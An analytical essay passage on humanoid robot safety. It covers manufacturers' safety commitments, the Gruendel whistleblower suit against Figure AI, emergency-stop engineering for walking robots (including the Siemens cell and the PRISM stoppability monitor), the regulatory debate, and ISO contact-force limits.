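The commitment should survive a sale of the company or a change of management. Boston Dynamics has belonged to Google, SoftBank and Hyundai within about a decade, and a chief executive's remark in an interview binds at most that chief executive. Finally, the commitment should cover the whole fleet throughout its life. Most statements concern the time of first sale, but prototypes work among employees for years before then, and a robot sold in 2027 may have had dozens of software updates and a second owner by 2032.

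These five tests measure how firmly a company has bound itself, so a promise can do well on all of them and still protect hardly anybody. For example, a maker could promise to paint every robot's hands orange, publish photographs and pay a fine for each hand left grey.

### What the makers have said

At Davos on 22 January 2026, Musk said that Tesla would probably sell Optimus to the public by the end of 2027. The Irish Times' *Tesla to sell Optimus robots to public next year, Elon Musk says* (2026) reports that sales would begin when Tesla was "confident that it's very high reliability, very high safety", with a very high range of functions as well. This could be a promise to wait until then, or only a prediction of when Tesla would feel ready. The raw transcript, which Gigafact's *By the end of next year I think would be selling humanoid* (2026) reproduces, supports the second reading,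 because Musk gives the date and then says "That's when we are confident". Engadget's *Elon Musk just told Davos that Tesla will sell humanoid robots* describes the condition as an excuse prepared in advance for missing the date.

Even if Musk meant it as a promise, only Tesla knows how confident it is. "Very high safety" is also not defined by a number, and an injury rate that seems tiny for one robot can still mean many people are hurt across a large fleet. The condition applies only to public sales, so it excludes the robots in Tesla's factories and training programme.

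Adcock has similarly said that Figure will sell to consumers only once it has proven safety and reliability, and that any home robot will probably be leased, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). "Proven" is a better word than "confident" because a company can show a proof to other people, but it still matters who judges the proof and by what measure. Figure's best-known published result is a task completion rate. In September 2026 it said its robots had completed 237 of 420 household trials, or 56%, in 30 homes they had not trained in. This rate doesn't measure safety, because a robot can fail a task without endangering anyone, or injure a pet and still complete the task.

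Figure's safety chief, Robert Gruendel, made a more specific statement in January 2025. Kowatek's *Figure AI details plan to improve humanoid robot safety in the workplace* reports that he announced a formal plan to have an independent laboratory certify the robot's battery, electrical system and functional safety control system to industrial standards. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, had recognized the laboratory.

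The American-Norwegian company 1X is taking pre-orders for a home robot called NEO, which costs $20,000 to buy or $499 a month, with a refundable $200 deposit. These terms include no safety commitment. 1X also lets owners schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated tasks. This supervision might make the robot safer, but 1X offers it as a way to get chores done. To make it a safety commitment, 1X would have to promise that NEO will never attempt a new kind of task in a home unless a person is watching.

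Agility's best-known public statement on the subject is a criticism of its competitors. Melonee Wise, then a senior executive there, told a conference panel in 2024 that many humanoids had no stop and that this was "against the safety standard". She made no commitment on Agility's behalf, though selling a robot without a stop would now embarrass the company. Agility keeps its robots behind Plexiglas at a car-parts factory, which any visitor can see, but it hasn't committed to continuing this practice and could end it at any time. Agility and Boston Dynamics both signed the 2022 pledge not to arm their robots, which is the firmest commitment in the table below but doesn't address accidents.

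| Statement | Specific? | Can outsiders see a breach? | Fixed cost of a breach? | Binds a new owner? | Whole fleet, whole life? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla: public sale once "confident" of very high safety | No | No | None | Not stated | No, public sales only |
| Figure: outside laboratory to certify battery, electrics and safety controls | Largely, but no deadline | Only if someone publishes the result | None | Not stated | Not stated |
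| Figure: consumer sales only after proof of safety | No | No | None | Not stated | No, consumer sales only |
| 1X: order terms for NEO | Yes, about money | Yes, the buyer can | The deposit is refundable | Probably, as a contract | No safety promise |
| Agility and Boston Dynamics: no arming of their own robots | Yes | Sometimes | None | Not stated | Partly, since they check customers only "when possible" |

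None of the safety statements sets a penalty for a company that fails to do what it said, and companies rarely agree to such penalties voluntarily. Anyone relying on these statements is therefore relying on the companies' fear of damaging their reputations.

### Gruendel v. Figure AI

Figure's certification plan is the most specific of the accident-related statements in the table, and the engineer who announced it is now suing the company.

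Some of the facts appear to be undisputed. Gruendel, who had worked on safety at Amazon, joined Figure in the autumn of 2024. Robotics 24/7's *Figure AI intends to ship 100,000 humanoids by 2029* reports that in late January 2025 Figure announced a Center for the Advancement of Humanoid Safety and a plan to ship 100,000 robots in four years. Gruendel was to lead the centre. Its staff would test the robots' stability, how well they detected people and how they navigated, according to Digital Watch's *Figure AI tackles workplace safety for robots*. The work was clearly needed, since humanoids at the time lacked even an emergency stop button, as heise online's *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots* noted.

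Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025. Two weeks later, Figure (2025) announced that investors had committed more than $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion. On 21 November, Gruendel sued in the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

The rest is alleged in the complaint, which Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* describes in detail. Gruendel says that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures, incident reporting system or risk assessment process. He also says the only other person responsible for worker safety was a contractor whose experience was in chip manufacturing. According to him, Adcock and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, approved his first safety roadmap but told him they disliked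 written product requirements. That would matter a great deal if true, because an engineer can't show that a robot meets safety requirements nobody has written down.

Gruendel says Adcock asked him in early 2025 what it would take to put the robots in homes. He says he wrote a second roadmap, but Adcock skipped the meeting about it and ignored a shorter version. He also alleges that his regular safety meetings with Adcock went from weekly to quarterly.

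The allegation about bone-breaking force comes from impact tests in July 2025 on the Figure 02, the model used at BMW. Gruendel says the robot moved at "super-human speed" and hit with twenty times the force that causes pain. By his calculation, this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. A robot this powerful can still be safe to work beside if something reliably limits its speed and force near people, but Gruendel alleges that Figure had no such protection. He says he told Adcock that the robot could cause "severe permanent injury", got no answer, and then urged Edelberg to move staff away from the robots.

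Gruendel also describes near misses. One robot malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator beside an employee, leaving a gash a quarter of an inch (6 millimetres) deep in its stainless-steel door. Another came within two feet of kicking someone in the head, according to *'Skull-Cracking Force'*, a trade blog's summary of the complaint. He says Figure dropped a project to certify an emergency stop, and removed another safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

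Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* reports Gruendel's allegation that he presented a safety roadmap to two prospective investors and that Figure "gutted" it in the same month that the funding round closed. He had warned executives that this could look fraudulent. Since he left before Figure announced the round, he presumably means that it closed before the announcement. If he is right, investors with a billion dollars at stake did not get a safety promise that lasted beyond the deal, and a family renting one robot has little reason to expect a more lasting one.

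Figure denies all this. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had "terminated" Gruendel "for poor performance" and that his claims were "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". Gruendel says that Figure gave him a different reason at the time, a "change in business direction". He also says that the day after the impact tests, a vice-president told him he was getting a raise of $10,000 a year and praised his "continued growth and impact". According to Gruendel, the same man dismissed him weeks later. If he can document this, Figure will find it hard to defend its claim of "poor performance". But Figure can point to a LinkedIn post about its battery from 30 June 2025, in which Gruendel praised the company's "safety-forward approach". He could answer that a good battery doesn't show that the robot's arm is safe, or that employees seldom criticise their employer on LinkedIn.

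According to Modern Robotics & A.I., no trial had tested any of the claims by early December 2026. A verdict might not settle the safety question. Under California law, a worker who reports a danger needs only a reasonable belief that there is a problem, so Gruendel could win even if the robots were safer than he thought. He could also lose because Figure had another good reason to dismiss him, even if the robots were dangerous.

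Figure's robots have moved closer to its staff. techAU's *Figure show off dozens of humanoid robots walking the campus* describes a video Adcock released in November 2026, in which dozens of the newer Figure 03 robots walk slowly around headquarters among people, with no barriers, and do little work. Adcock says the campus has "well over a thousand" robots and 700 to 800 staff. Figure's promise about consumer sales doesn't protect the people who already share a building with the Figure 03, though the newer model may well be safer.

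### Is fear of one bad accident enough?

There is a serious argument that makers need no outside pressure to keep their robots safe. Almost all of Figure's $39 billion value depends on robots it has not yet sold. If a home camera recorded a humanoid killing a child, customers and investors might abandon the maker within days. Adding even one percentage point to the risk of losing everything would cost Figure's owners an expected $390 million, which would pay for a great deal of testing. The maker also understands its robots better than any regulator does. On this view, a safety commitment needs no penalty clause because customers and investors will punish a maker that breaks it.

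The case of Cruise, a driverless car subsidiary of General Motors, suggests that an accident can put a company of this kind out of business. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business. Cruise's managers had good reason to fear such an accident beforehand, but that did not prevent it.

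One reason is that being late can also ruin a maker. Suppose that waiting a year for certification gives a start-up a 20% chance of losing its market to a rival, while shipping now carries a 2% chance of a ruinous accident. The owners will ship, and so will their rivals, although all of them might have preferred that everyone wait. Gruendel's complaint describes a company under this sort of pressure, quoting the core value "Move Fast & Be Technically Fearless" and a vice-president who allegedly said that Adcock "would shoot us" if they followed Gruendel's safety requirements. Defenders of voluntary promises can reply that customers push for safety, as BMW did with its barriers. That seems right for car factories, which employ safety engineers, but households have nobody in that role.

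The harm also falls largely on people outside the company. The company's owners can lose no more than they invested, however many people its robots injure, and most injuries are too small to ruin anyone financially. Robots hit two children at Chinese shows in the first half of 2026, yet worldwide shipments in those six months were almost four times those of a year earlier, by Counterpoint's count. Neither child was badly hurt, so this doesn't show how buyers would react to a death, but it suggests that a maker could keep selling robots that regularly cause bruises and broken fingers. Injured people can sue, which should lead insurers to charge careless makers more. This helps, but victims need evidence about what the robot did and what the maker knew, and most of it is on the maker's own servers.

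Secrecy seems the most damaging objection, because a reputation suffers only from what people learn. Fear of ruin also gives managers a reason to hide bad news. California suspended Cruise partly because it judged that the company had misrepresented the accident. If Gruendel's account is accurate, the public heard about a safety centre in January 2025 but heard nothing in July about the impact tests. Employees or lawsuits may still reveal the truth. Gruendel went to court, and according to the law firm Cooley (2026), investors sued General Motors and Cruise for allegedly overstating how ready their cars were. But lawsuits come late, and employees who speak out have to risk their careers.

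A maker could write a much more credible promise than any in the table. It could promise that no robot will work within reach of people, including its own staff, until a named laboratory has certified the stop function and published the report. It could repeat the certification for every update that affects movement, disclose injuries and near misses within a month, and deposit money with a third party that would pay it out if the maker broke its promise. To bind a future owner, it could put the same terms into its leases and sales contracts and require anyone who buys the company to take them on. This would be slow and expensive, and a maker that did it alone would fall behind its rivals. Makers that intend to keep their promises therefore have good reason to want a law that holds every maker to the same terms.

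## Stopping a robot that falls when its power is cut

A laboratory certifying a walking robot's stop function would first have to decide what counts as stopping. This is easy for most machines: pressing the red button cuts the power, and the saw blade or conveyor belt comes to rest. Power off is the classical safe state, and nothing has to keep working to maintain it, so the machine stays harmless even if its software crashes and its sensors fail. Engineers call such a machine fail-passive.

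Some machines do not stop safely when their power is cut. A crane that lifts with an electromagnet would drop its load, and a heavy roller may spin for another minute when its motor could have braked it in seconds. IEC 60204-1, the main international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, therefore distinguishes three stop categories, which the survey *Physical AI* (2026) summarises. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately and lets the machine come to rest without control. A category 1 stop brakes the machine under control and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brakes it under control but leaves the power on. An emergency stop normally has to be category 0 or 1, but the standard allows an exception where keeping the power on prevents further hazards and something monitors that the machine stays still.

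| Stop category | Industrial arm bolted to the floor | Humanoid in mid-stride |
|---|---|---|
| 0: power off at once | Brakes clamp the joints and the arm stands still | Falls |
| 1: controlled stop, then power off | Slows down along its path, then stands still | Regains its balance, then falls unless it has sat or lain down first |
| 2: controlled stop, power stays on | Holds its position | Stands for as long as its balance control works |

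Category 0 is the most dependable stop for a saw, but it makes a walking humanoid fall, and Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out that the fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. Category 1 only delays the fall unless the robot is off its feet before the power is cut. Category 2 keeps the robot upright but loses the advantage of the classical safe state, because the battery, motors, sensors and balance software must all keep working while it stands.

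### Stopping in mid-step

How well a humanoid can stop depends on where it is in its stride. With both feet on the ground, it has a wide base and can slow down quickly. With one foot in the air, it usually has to finish the step before it can stop, because its body is already moving past the foot it is standing on.

A moving robot can keep from falling by stepping forward, as people do when they trip on a kerb. The capture point is where the foot has to land for the body to come to rest above it. In the simplest model, which treats the robot as a weight on top of a massless leg, the capture point lies ahead of the weight by its speed multiplied by √(*h*/*g*), where *h* is its height above the ground and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If the weight is 0.7 metres up, the foot has to land 27 centimetres ahead at one metre per second and 80 centimetres ahead at three. The longer step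 is probably too long for the Unitree G1, which is about 1.3 metres tall, so it would need several steps to stop from that speed, or it would fall.

Stopping harder is not always safer. If a moving humanoid plants its feet and tries to stand still at once, the rest of its body keeps moving and the robot can tip over, even though each joint has done exactly what the stop command required. Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) accounted for this when training a stop controller for the G1 in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*. They rewarded the controller for taking good braking steps while the robot was moving fast, and required a tidy standing posture only once it had slowed down.

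The stop instruction for a humanoid has to be something like "stop as fast as you can without falling", whereas a saw's designer can treat "stop as fast as possible" as safe. How quickly a humanoid can stop without falling changes from one moment of its stride to the next.

### The Siemens cell

In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, published in August 2026, a group of Siemens engineers tried to find out how much of a humanoid's stop function existing methods can already certify (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026). They put a G1 in a partly enclosed cell of about 3 by 1.5 metres, where it carried a one-inch cube between two stations along a conveyor. The conveyor closed off most of the cell. Across the open side they mounted a light curtain, a row of light beams that detects anything passing through.

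The stop function consists of detection, evaluation and reaction. The light curtain and an emergency stop button provide the detection signals. A fail-safe PLC, an industrial computer that constantly checks itself for faults, evaluates these signals and sends a stop order if one is needed, over a wireless link with its own error checks. A program on the robot receives the order and commands the walking controller to stop the robot and keep it standing still. The robot stays there until a person has cleared the cell and confirmed the restart.

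For comparison, Ding and colleagues used a published Siemens design for the emergency stop of an ordinary machine. In that design, detection contributes about 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, evaluation 5.0 and reaction 1.45. The total of 7.35 per billion hours is less than a tenth of the limit for PL e, and amounts to about one dangerous failure in 15,500 years of continuous running. A million machines that each ran 2,000 hours a year would have about 15 such failures a year.

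The reaction part gets its excellent figure from two contactors, heavy-duty relays that physically disconnect the motors. If one sticks, the other still cuts the power, and a monitoring circuit reports the fault. The humanoid cell has no contactors because cutting the power would make the robot fall. It instead uses a wireless message, an ordinary onboard computer with no safety rating, and Unitree's proprietary walking software. Nobody has established how often that combination fails dangerously.

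This matters because the failure rates of the three parts add up. Suppose, for illustration, that the walking software failed to complete a stop once in 10,000 hours. That would be about 17,000 times the combined rate of the detection and evaluation parts, so a better light curtain would not noticeably reduce the total failure rate. Ding and colleagues therefore claim no performance level for the whole system. They also haven't yet recalculated the reference figures for their own curtain and PLC, though that should be routine.

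They are also unsure which stop category applies. They suggest that the robot's controlled halt resembles category 1, but category 2 seems to fit better while the robot remains standing under power. If so, the emergency stop of a standing humanoid would have to qualify under the exception in IEC 60204-1, and someone would have to show that the robot's standstill is reliably monitored.

The measurements are encouraging but limited. The robot came to rest 0.3 to 1.0 seconds after receiving the order, and the worst-case response of the whole chain was about 1.1 seconds. Ding and colleagues then cut communication with the robot in four ways, three times each: they switched off the wireless access point, disconnected its antenna, unplugged its network cable and stopped the PLC. In all 12 trials, the robot detected the lost connection and came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

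Twelve successes are compatible with a true failure rate of about one in five. The robot was small, carried a one-inch cube and walked on a floor its operators had chosen. Ding and colleagues report results only for the lost connection, apart from the timings, although the test plan also included people breaking the light curtain while the robot walked, picked up the cube or put it down. They left for later work the stopping distance at different speeds, the number of false alarms, the share of working time lost to stops, and how many lost data packets the link can tolerate. They also did not test what happens when the balance software fails during a stop, the failure a contactor would have covered.

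### How far away people have to be

A stop that takes a second is safe only if people are more than a second away. The standard ISO 13855 turns this into a formula for placing a light curtain:

S = K · T + C

S is the minimum distance between the curtain and the hazard, K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the time from detection to standstill, and C is an allowance for how far someone can reach through the curtain before it reacts. For a walking person, the standard sets K at 1,600 millimetres per second. In the Siemens cell, T is 1.1 seconds, so the curtain must be at least 1.76 metres (K · T) plus C from the robot. For a fine-meshed curtain, C is eight times the amount by which the smallest object it can detect exceeds 14 millimetres. A curtain that detects objects as small as 30 millimetres across would add 128 millimetres, for a total of about 1.89 metres.

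That is a lot of space in a cell measuring 3 by 1.5 metres. If a long side is open, the cell is only 1.5 metres deep, and the curtain would have to stand at least 26 centimetres outside it even if the robot never left the back wall. If a short side is open, the robot could use only the 1.24 metres farthest from the opening.

The robot's own stopping time accounts for almost all of this distance. Detection, evaluation and the wireless message together take at most about a tenth of a second in normal operation, which adds 16 centimetres. The robot's slowest stop takes 0.7 seconds longer than its fastest, which adds 1.12 metres. The designer has to plan for the slowest stop because a person may walk in when the robot doesn't have both feet on the ground.

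The 1.1-second figure may be slightly too low. It assumes the normal wireless delay of up to 39 milliseconds, but the system waits up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the connection as lost. With the longer delay, the worst-case times add up to about 1.27 seconds, which is consistent with the slowest of the communication trials and raises K · T to just over two metres.

The formula also assumes the hazard stays in place. A robot walking towards the curtain at half a metre per second could cover up to another 55 centimetres in 1.1 seconds. Ding and colleagues address this by limiting the robot's speed and where it may walk. If the stop fails and the robot topples outwards, it can reach about 1.3 metres further, which the formula doesn't include.

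A factory usually has room to keep people two or three metres from the robot, but most kitchens don't. People also won't install light curtains in their kitchens, so the robot would have to detect people in every direction with its own cameras. A household robot would have to move slowly enough, or be light and soft enough, that a late stop wouldn't matter much.

### Predicting whether a stop will work

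Someone may press the button when the robot can no longer stop safely, so it would help to know about such moments in advance. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, March 2026), a joint project of Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens, presents PRISM, a method that trains a neural network to recognise them.

The method uses a fallback controller, a fixed program that takes over when someone orders a stop and tries to bring the robot to a stable stance with both feet on the ground. The safe-stoppability of a state, meaning the robot's posture and motion at one instant, is the probability that this controller will reach the stance within a time limit without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint pushed past its limits. This probability depends on both the robot and the controller, so a better controller would make more states safe.

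Measuring this probability on a real robot would mean pushing it over thousands of times, which is impractical, so Sun and colleagues used a simulator. They recorded a G1 as it carried an object from a conveyor cart to another place and put it down. They loaded the recorded states into the simulator, triggered the fallback controller from each one, and labelled the state safe or unsafe according to the result. They trained the monitor to predict this label from the state.

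Most states in a well-practised task are plainly safe, so sampling them does little to improve the monitor. PRISM therefore samples in rounds. After each round, it finds the parts of the task where the monitor's predictions were worst, which tend to lie near the boundary between safe and unsafe states, and samples those densely and the rest sparsely. In simulation, with about 7,300 samples, the monitor recognised 87.9% of unsafe states when PRISM chose the samples and 78.3% when they were evenly spaced. Evenly spaced sampling reached 89.2% with over 12,000 samples, so PRISM's main benefit is that it needs less data.

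The monitor flagged unsafe states mostly around the times when the robot picked up or put down the object, and walking was comparatively safe. In a typical failed stop, the robot's legs stayed where they were, but its arms hit something on their way to the resting position because the fallback controller had no information about the surroundings. A robot can therefore keep its balance during a stop and still drive an elbow into a person standing beside it.

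In five runs on the real robot that were not used in its training, the monitor correctly flagged 94.1% of the unsafe states but raised false alarms in 30.0% of the safe ones. The labels for these runs appear to come from replaying the recordings in the simulator, so the figures measure how well the monitor's output matches simulated stops. A real robot might fall where the simulated one did not.

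The monitor's accuracy also depends on the floor. When Sun and colleagues raised the friction in the simulator, accuracy on unsafe states fell from 88.8% to 74.7%. On a normal floor the feet slip slightly as the robot brakes, which absorbs some of the energy, but on a high-friction floor they stick and the body tips over the edge of the foot. Robots in a fleet will walk on rubber mats, carpets and wet tiles, and a monitor tested on one of these surfaces may be badly wrong on another.

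### Does 99% accuracy amount to SIL 2?

Sun and colleagues also varied how cautious the monitor was. In a balanced setting, it recognised 94.05% of unsafe and 93.58% of safe states in simulation. In the most cautious setting, it recognised 99.38% of the unsafe states but only 62.05% of the safe ones. They argue that a reliability above 99% satisfies the requirements of SIL 2, and that the monitor can therefore meet the conditions for real-world use.

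A monitor's classification accuracy is not enough to show that it meets SIL 2. For machinery, SIL 2 means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, and the percentage of correctly classified states is not an hourly rate. Converting it to one requires knowing how often the robot is in an unsafe state when somebody needs it to stop. Suppose a person walks into the robot's area once in an eight-hour shift, and the robot is in an unsafe state one time in ten. If the monitor misses 0.62% of those states, the robot will attempt an unsafe stop without warning about once in 13,000 hours, which is nearly 80 times more often than SIL 2 allows. The result would change with different assumptions about how often people enter and how often the robot is in an unsafe state when they do, and the accuracy figure provides neither.

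The claim may come from IEC 61508, the general standard behind the SIL grades, which has a separate scale for safety functions needed no more than about once a year, such as opening a relief valve in a chemical plant. On that scale, SIL 2 means failing less than once in a hundred demands. But a humanoid among people will have to stop far more often than once a year, so the scale does not apply to it. SIL 2 also requires evidence about hardware faults and about how the developers wrote and checked the software, which test accuracy does not provide.

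Ding, Cui and Wang, three of the Siemens engineers who worked on PRISM, take a more modest view in their August study, writing that a monitor of this kind can shrink the remaining risk but does not by itself provide a certifiable argument. That seems right. The monitor is useful for finding where a stop is likely to fail, so that engineers can change the task or improve the fallback controller. At its most cautious setting, it would raise the alarm in more than a third of safe states, which would make it very annoying to work with.

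A warning also doesn't determine what the robot should do instead. Long and colleagues (September 2026) let the robot choose between two responses. It tries to stop upright if two separate estimates agree, over the last five control steps, that it can. Otherwise it switches its motors to damping, so that the joints resist movement like a door closer and the robot sinks instead of dropping.

The stop controller succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 simulated stops that began from human movements it had not been trained on. It performed well at speeds below two metres per second, but much worse somewhere between two and three. In a separate test, the decision rule wrongly approved 31 of 797 stops that ended in failure. It also rejected 1,491 of 15,364 stops that would have succeeded. The robot would therefore deliberately go down in about one in ten cases where it could have stayed on its feet, and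 whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on who is standing nearby.

They repeated the test on a real G1 with five movements, 30 times each. Four of the movements led to one to three failures each, and the most difficult led to 28. The ranking agrees with the simulation, but they did not record the robot's posture in these trials and inferred the falls from the outputs of the estimators they were testing. Counting the falls on video would have given better evidence.

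### Sitting down, collapsing and rolling

If some falls are unavoidable, a maker can try to make them less harmful, prevent them by changing the robot's shape, or keep people out of the way. Agility has tried several of these in turn with its robot Digit. According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the third generation had only a remote stop button. The company then added an external safety controller, but the robot fell when communication with it failed. Agility next put a safety PLC inside the robot and added a category 1 stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, this stop keeps the power on until the robot can halt gently without falling. Agility decided this was still not enough to protect people nearby, and kept the barriers.

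Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is supposed to work without them. It moves aside or stands still when it detects someone at a distance, and can bend its legs and sit down when a person comes very close. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* describes this as a move from an on/off switch to graded responses. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, was more struck by how much the crouch looks like cowering.

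Sitting down addresses the problem in the table above, because a robot that has reached the floor under its own control can lose power without falling any further. This is close to the classical safe state. An older Agility idea is similar. FutureParty's *Humanoid Robots Get Kill Switches* quotes a report that Digit lies in a "fetal position" when it powers off. But the robot needs working motors and some time to get down, and neither account gives the time. The time matters because someone who comes round a corner at walking speed covers 1.6 metres in a second. Digit 5 also has to detect the person first, and Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, has described the computer that does this as part of a safety case the company is still building.

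Agility has more experience than most, with over 65,000 hours of operation at nine customer sites, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). But the earlier models had to work behind barriers, so we can learn a good deal from those hours about how often Digit falls and much less about what happens when it falls near someone. Customers should get early access to Digit 5 in the first half of 2027.

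Neura Robotics, a German company, has a fallback for when its 80-kilogram 4NE1 can no longer sit down. Its founder, David Reger, told the Wall Street Journal that if a knee joint stops responding, the robot tries to recover its balance and otherwise collapses onto itself like an imploding building, as Mint reports. Falling straight down is safer for bystanders than toppling over because the robot lands on a much smaller patch of floor, but a person sitting on the floor beside it or a child holding its leg would still be inside that patch. A straight fall is also harder to achieve when the robot is already leaning, and Reger's description is not a test result.

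Researchers have worked for more than twenty years on controlling how robots fall. One early Japanese project borrowed from *ukemi*, the art of falling in judo, and later methods plan which parts of the body should touch the ground and in what order. Long and colleagues report that a recent system, SafeFall, predicts a fall on the G1 more than 400 milliseconds ahead with less than 0.1% false alarms. Most of this research aims to protect the robot, which may put bystanders at greater risk. Throwing out an arm to break the fall protects the expensive cameras in the robot's head, but the arm may hit someone who would otherwise have been out of reach. Contact limits address how badly a given blow would hurt, but they are useful only if the fall controller includes people in its calculations.

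Wheels avoid most of the problem. Dexmate, a company in the San Francisco Bay Area, puts the battery and electronics of its robots into a wheeled base, which keeps the centre of mass low. A heavy box at full reach or a steep ramp can still tip over a robot with long arms, so co-founder Yuzhe Qin's claim that "It will not fall" is too strong, but an engineer can calculate those limits beforehand and keep the robot within them. Contactors can then safely cut the power, as long as the arms have brakes so that they don't drop what they are holding. Some wheeled robots do balance actively, and ISO's draft standard for self-balancing industrial robots, ISO 25785-1, covers them along with walking ones. Wheeled bases can't handle stairs, kerbs or cluttered ground, but most warehouses, hospitals and factories don't have many of those, so a robot that works there may not need legs.

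Barriers remain the best-proven remedy. They work whatever the software does, provided they are strong enough and stand further away than the robot can fall. But they take up a lot of floor space. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, says a warehouse can't put 150 robots behind Plexiglas walls measuring 10 by 20 feet each. His objection is reasonable, since those walls would enclose about 2,800 square metres, but he also has a commercial interest in selling a robot that works without barriers. Barriers are also unsuitable for robots meant to hand things to people.

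For the next few years, the sensible order is probably wheels where the floor allows them, barriers where the work allows them, and slow walking with a controlled way of getting down for the rest. Low speed is the easiest of these measures to adopt, and it shortens both the step the robot needs to stop and the distance it travels while stopping, but it doesn't help a robot that loses power while standing still.

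### How strict should the rule be?

The Information reports that roboticists working on safety standards for industrial humanoids disagree about how strict the standards should be. According to FutureParty, much of the argument takes place in the Association for Advancing Automation, a trade group of more than 1,400 robotics companies, where some representatives want to put safety above everything else and others fear that heavy-handed rules would stifle innovation. They even debate whether robots should have an easily accessible stop button.

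The strict side argues that people most urgently need to stop a robot when its software has gone wrong, and that a stop that depends on the same software may then not work. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* calls for safety layers that don't depend on the AI being right, including zones around people that the robot's arms can't enter and a physical emergency brake. Traditional machinery already meets this demand, so it would be odd to hold an 80-kilogram walking robot to a lower standard.

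Opponents of strict rules can reply that a physical brake, which keeps a garage door from falling, would topple a humanoid if it locked the joints in mid-step. If every humanoid had to have an unconditional power cut, the robot would fall each time somebody pressed the button by mistake or out of mild concern, which will happen far more often than a real emergency. Makers also still disagree about the best way to stop, and a rule written in 2024 around halting upright might have ruled out sitting down. Small companies can't easily afford safety-rated computers and years of testing, so strict rules may leave the market to a few large firms.

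The argument for leaving the method of stopping open is convincing, because nobody yet knows which method is best. Prather proposes something similar in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, with agreed measurements of stability and rules for how a robot should behave when it becomes unstable. The argument about cost is weaker. If a robot can't be shown to stop because its computer has no safety rating, that is a reason to keep it behind a barrier, and its maker can still sell it for work there. Brad Porter, who runs the wheeled-robot company Cobot, says the risks need to be kept in perspective because his machines move at walking pace and have no crushing grip. He is right about his own robots, and a good rule would require less of them than of a heavy biped.

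The two sides may be thinking of different emergencies. When a person merely comes too close, the balance software still works, and a controlled stop is clearly better than a fall. When a robot is thrashing about, as one did in a Californian restaurant, a fall may well be less harmful, and somebody has to be able to cut the power whatever the software is doing. A rule could require the robot to first try to stop or sit down under control, and require an independent circuit with contactors to cut the power if the robot has not come to rest within, say, two seconds. The circuit would need a simple way to detect that the robot is at rest, and would have to leave the power on if the robot is standing still. Engineers could estimate the circuit's failure rate with existing methods, which nobody can do for the walking software.

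The fall itself would still be dangerous, which helps explain the dispute about the button. A person who presses a button on the robot's chest is standing where the robot may land. In a factory, the company can put the button on a wall or a remote control, train staff to step back and paint a line on the floor. At home, the person who most needs to stop the robot may be pinned against the sink by it and unable to reach a button placed elsewhere.

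## Keeping contact with people below the level of injury

A robot that may not stop in time needs another way to avoid hurting people. Designers of industrial robots have two established methods. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track how far away people are, and the robot slows as they come closer and stops before they can touch it. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch people, but its designer restricts its speed and force so that no part of a person's body takes more than a set load.

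### Keeping a distance

Speed and separation monitoring replaces the fixed line of a light curtain with a distance that a computer keeps recalculating. Slightly simplified, the distance is

S = K · (t₁ + t₂) + v · t₁ + B + C

where K and C are the approach speed and reach allowance from the light-curtain formula (C now also covers measurement errors), t₁ is the robot's reaction time, t₂ is its stopping time, v is its speed, and B is the distance it covers while braking.

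Suppose a humanoid walks at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds, and needs 0.8 seconds and 40 centimetres to stop. If a person approaches at the usual 1.6 metres per second, the robot has to start reacting when they are 1.94 metres plus C apart. If the robot walks at 0.25 metres per second and stops in 0.3 seconds, 0.7 metres plus C is enough, and the person's own approach accounts for nearly all of the 0.7 metres.

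The usual calculation assumes that the person keeps walking at a constant speed and that the person and robot are closest only after the robot has stopped. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes this as over-reactive and proposes also using the person's measured acceleration. That should prevent some unnecessary stops, but the robot then depends on predicting the movement of someone who may trip or turn round.

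The method works well in a warehouse aisle. It doesn't work for helping someone out of a chair, because the robot has to touch them. It also treats a robot at rest as harmless, but a humanoid can fall over while standing still.

### Limits for each part of the body

Power and force limiting requires figures for how hard a robot may touch someone. The international standards body ISO published these in 2016 in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. In 2025 it moved them unchanged into ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, 2026). The distance formula is now a binding part of that standard. The table of force limits remains guidance, but designers have to measure the forces and pressures of a contact (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, 2026).

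For most of the body, the limit is twice as high when the body part can recoil as when it is trapped, because tissue tolerates a brief blow better than a lasting squeeze. This increase does not apply to the head.

| Body region | Force limit, trapped | Force limit, free to recoil | Stiffness used in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 25 N/mm |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 10 N/mm |
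| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 75 N/mm |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 130 N | 150 N/mm |
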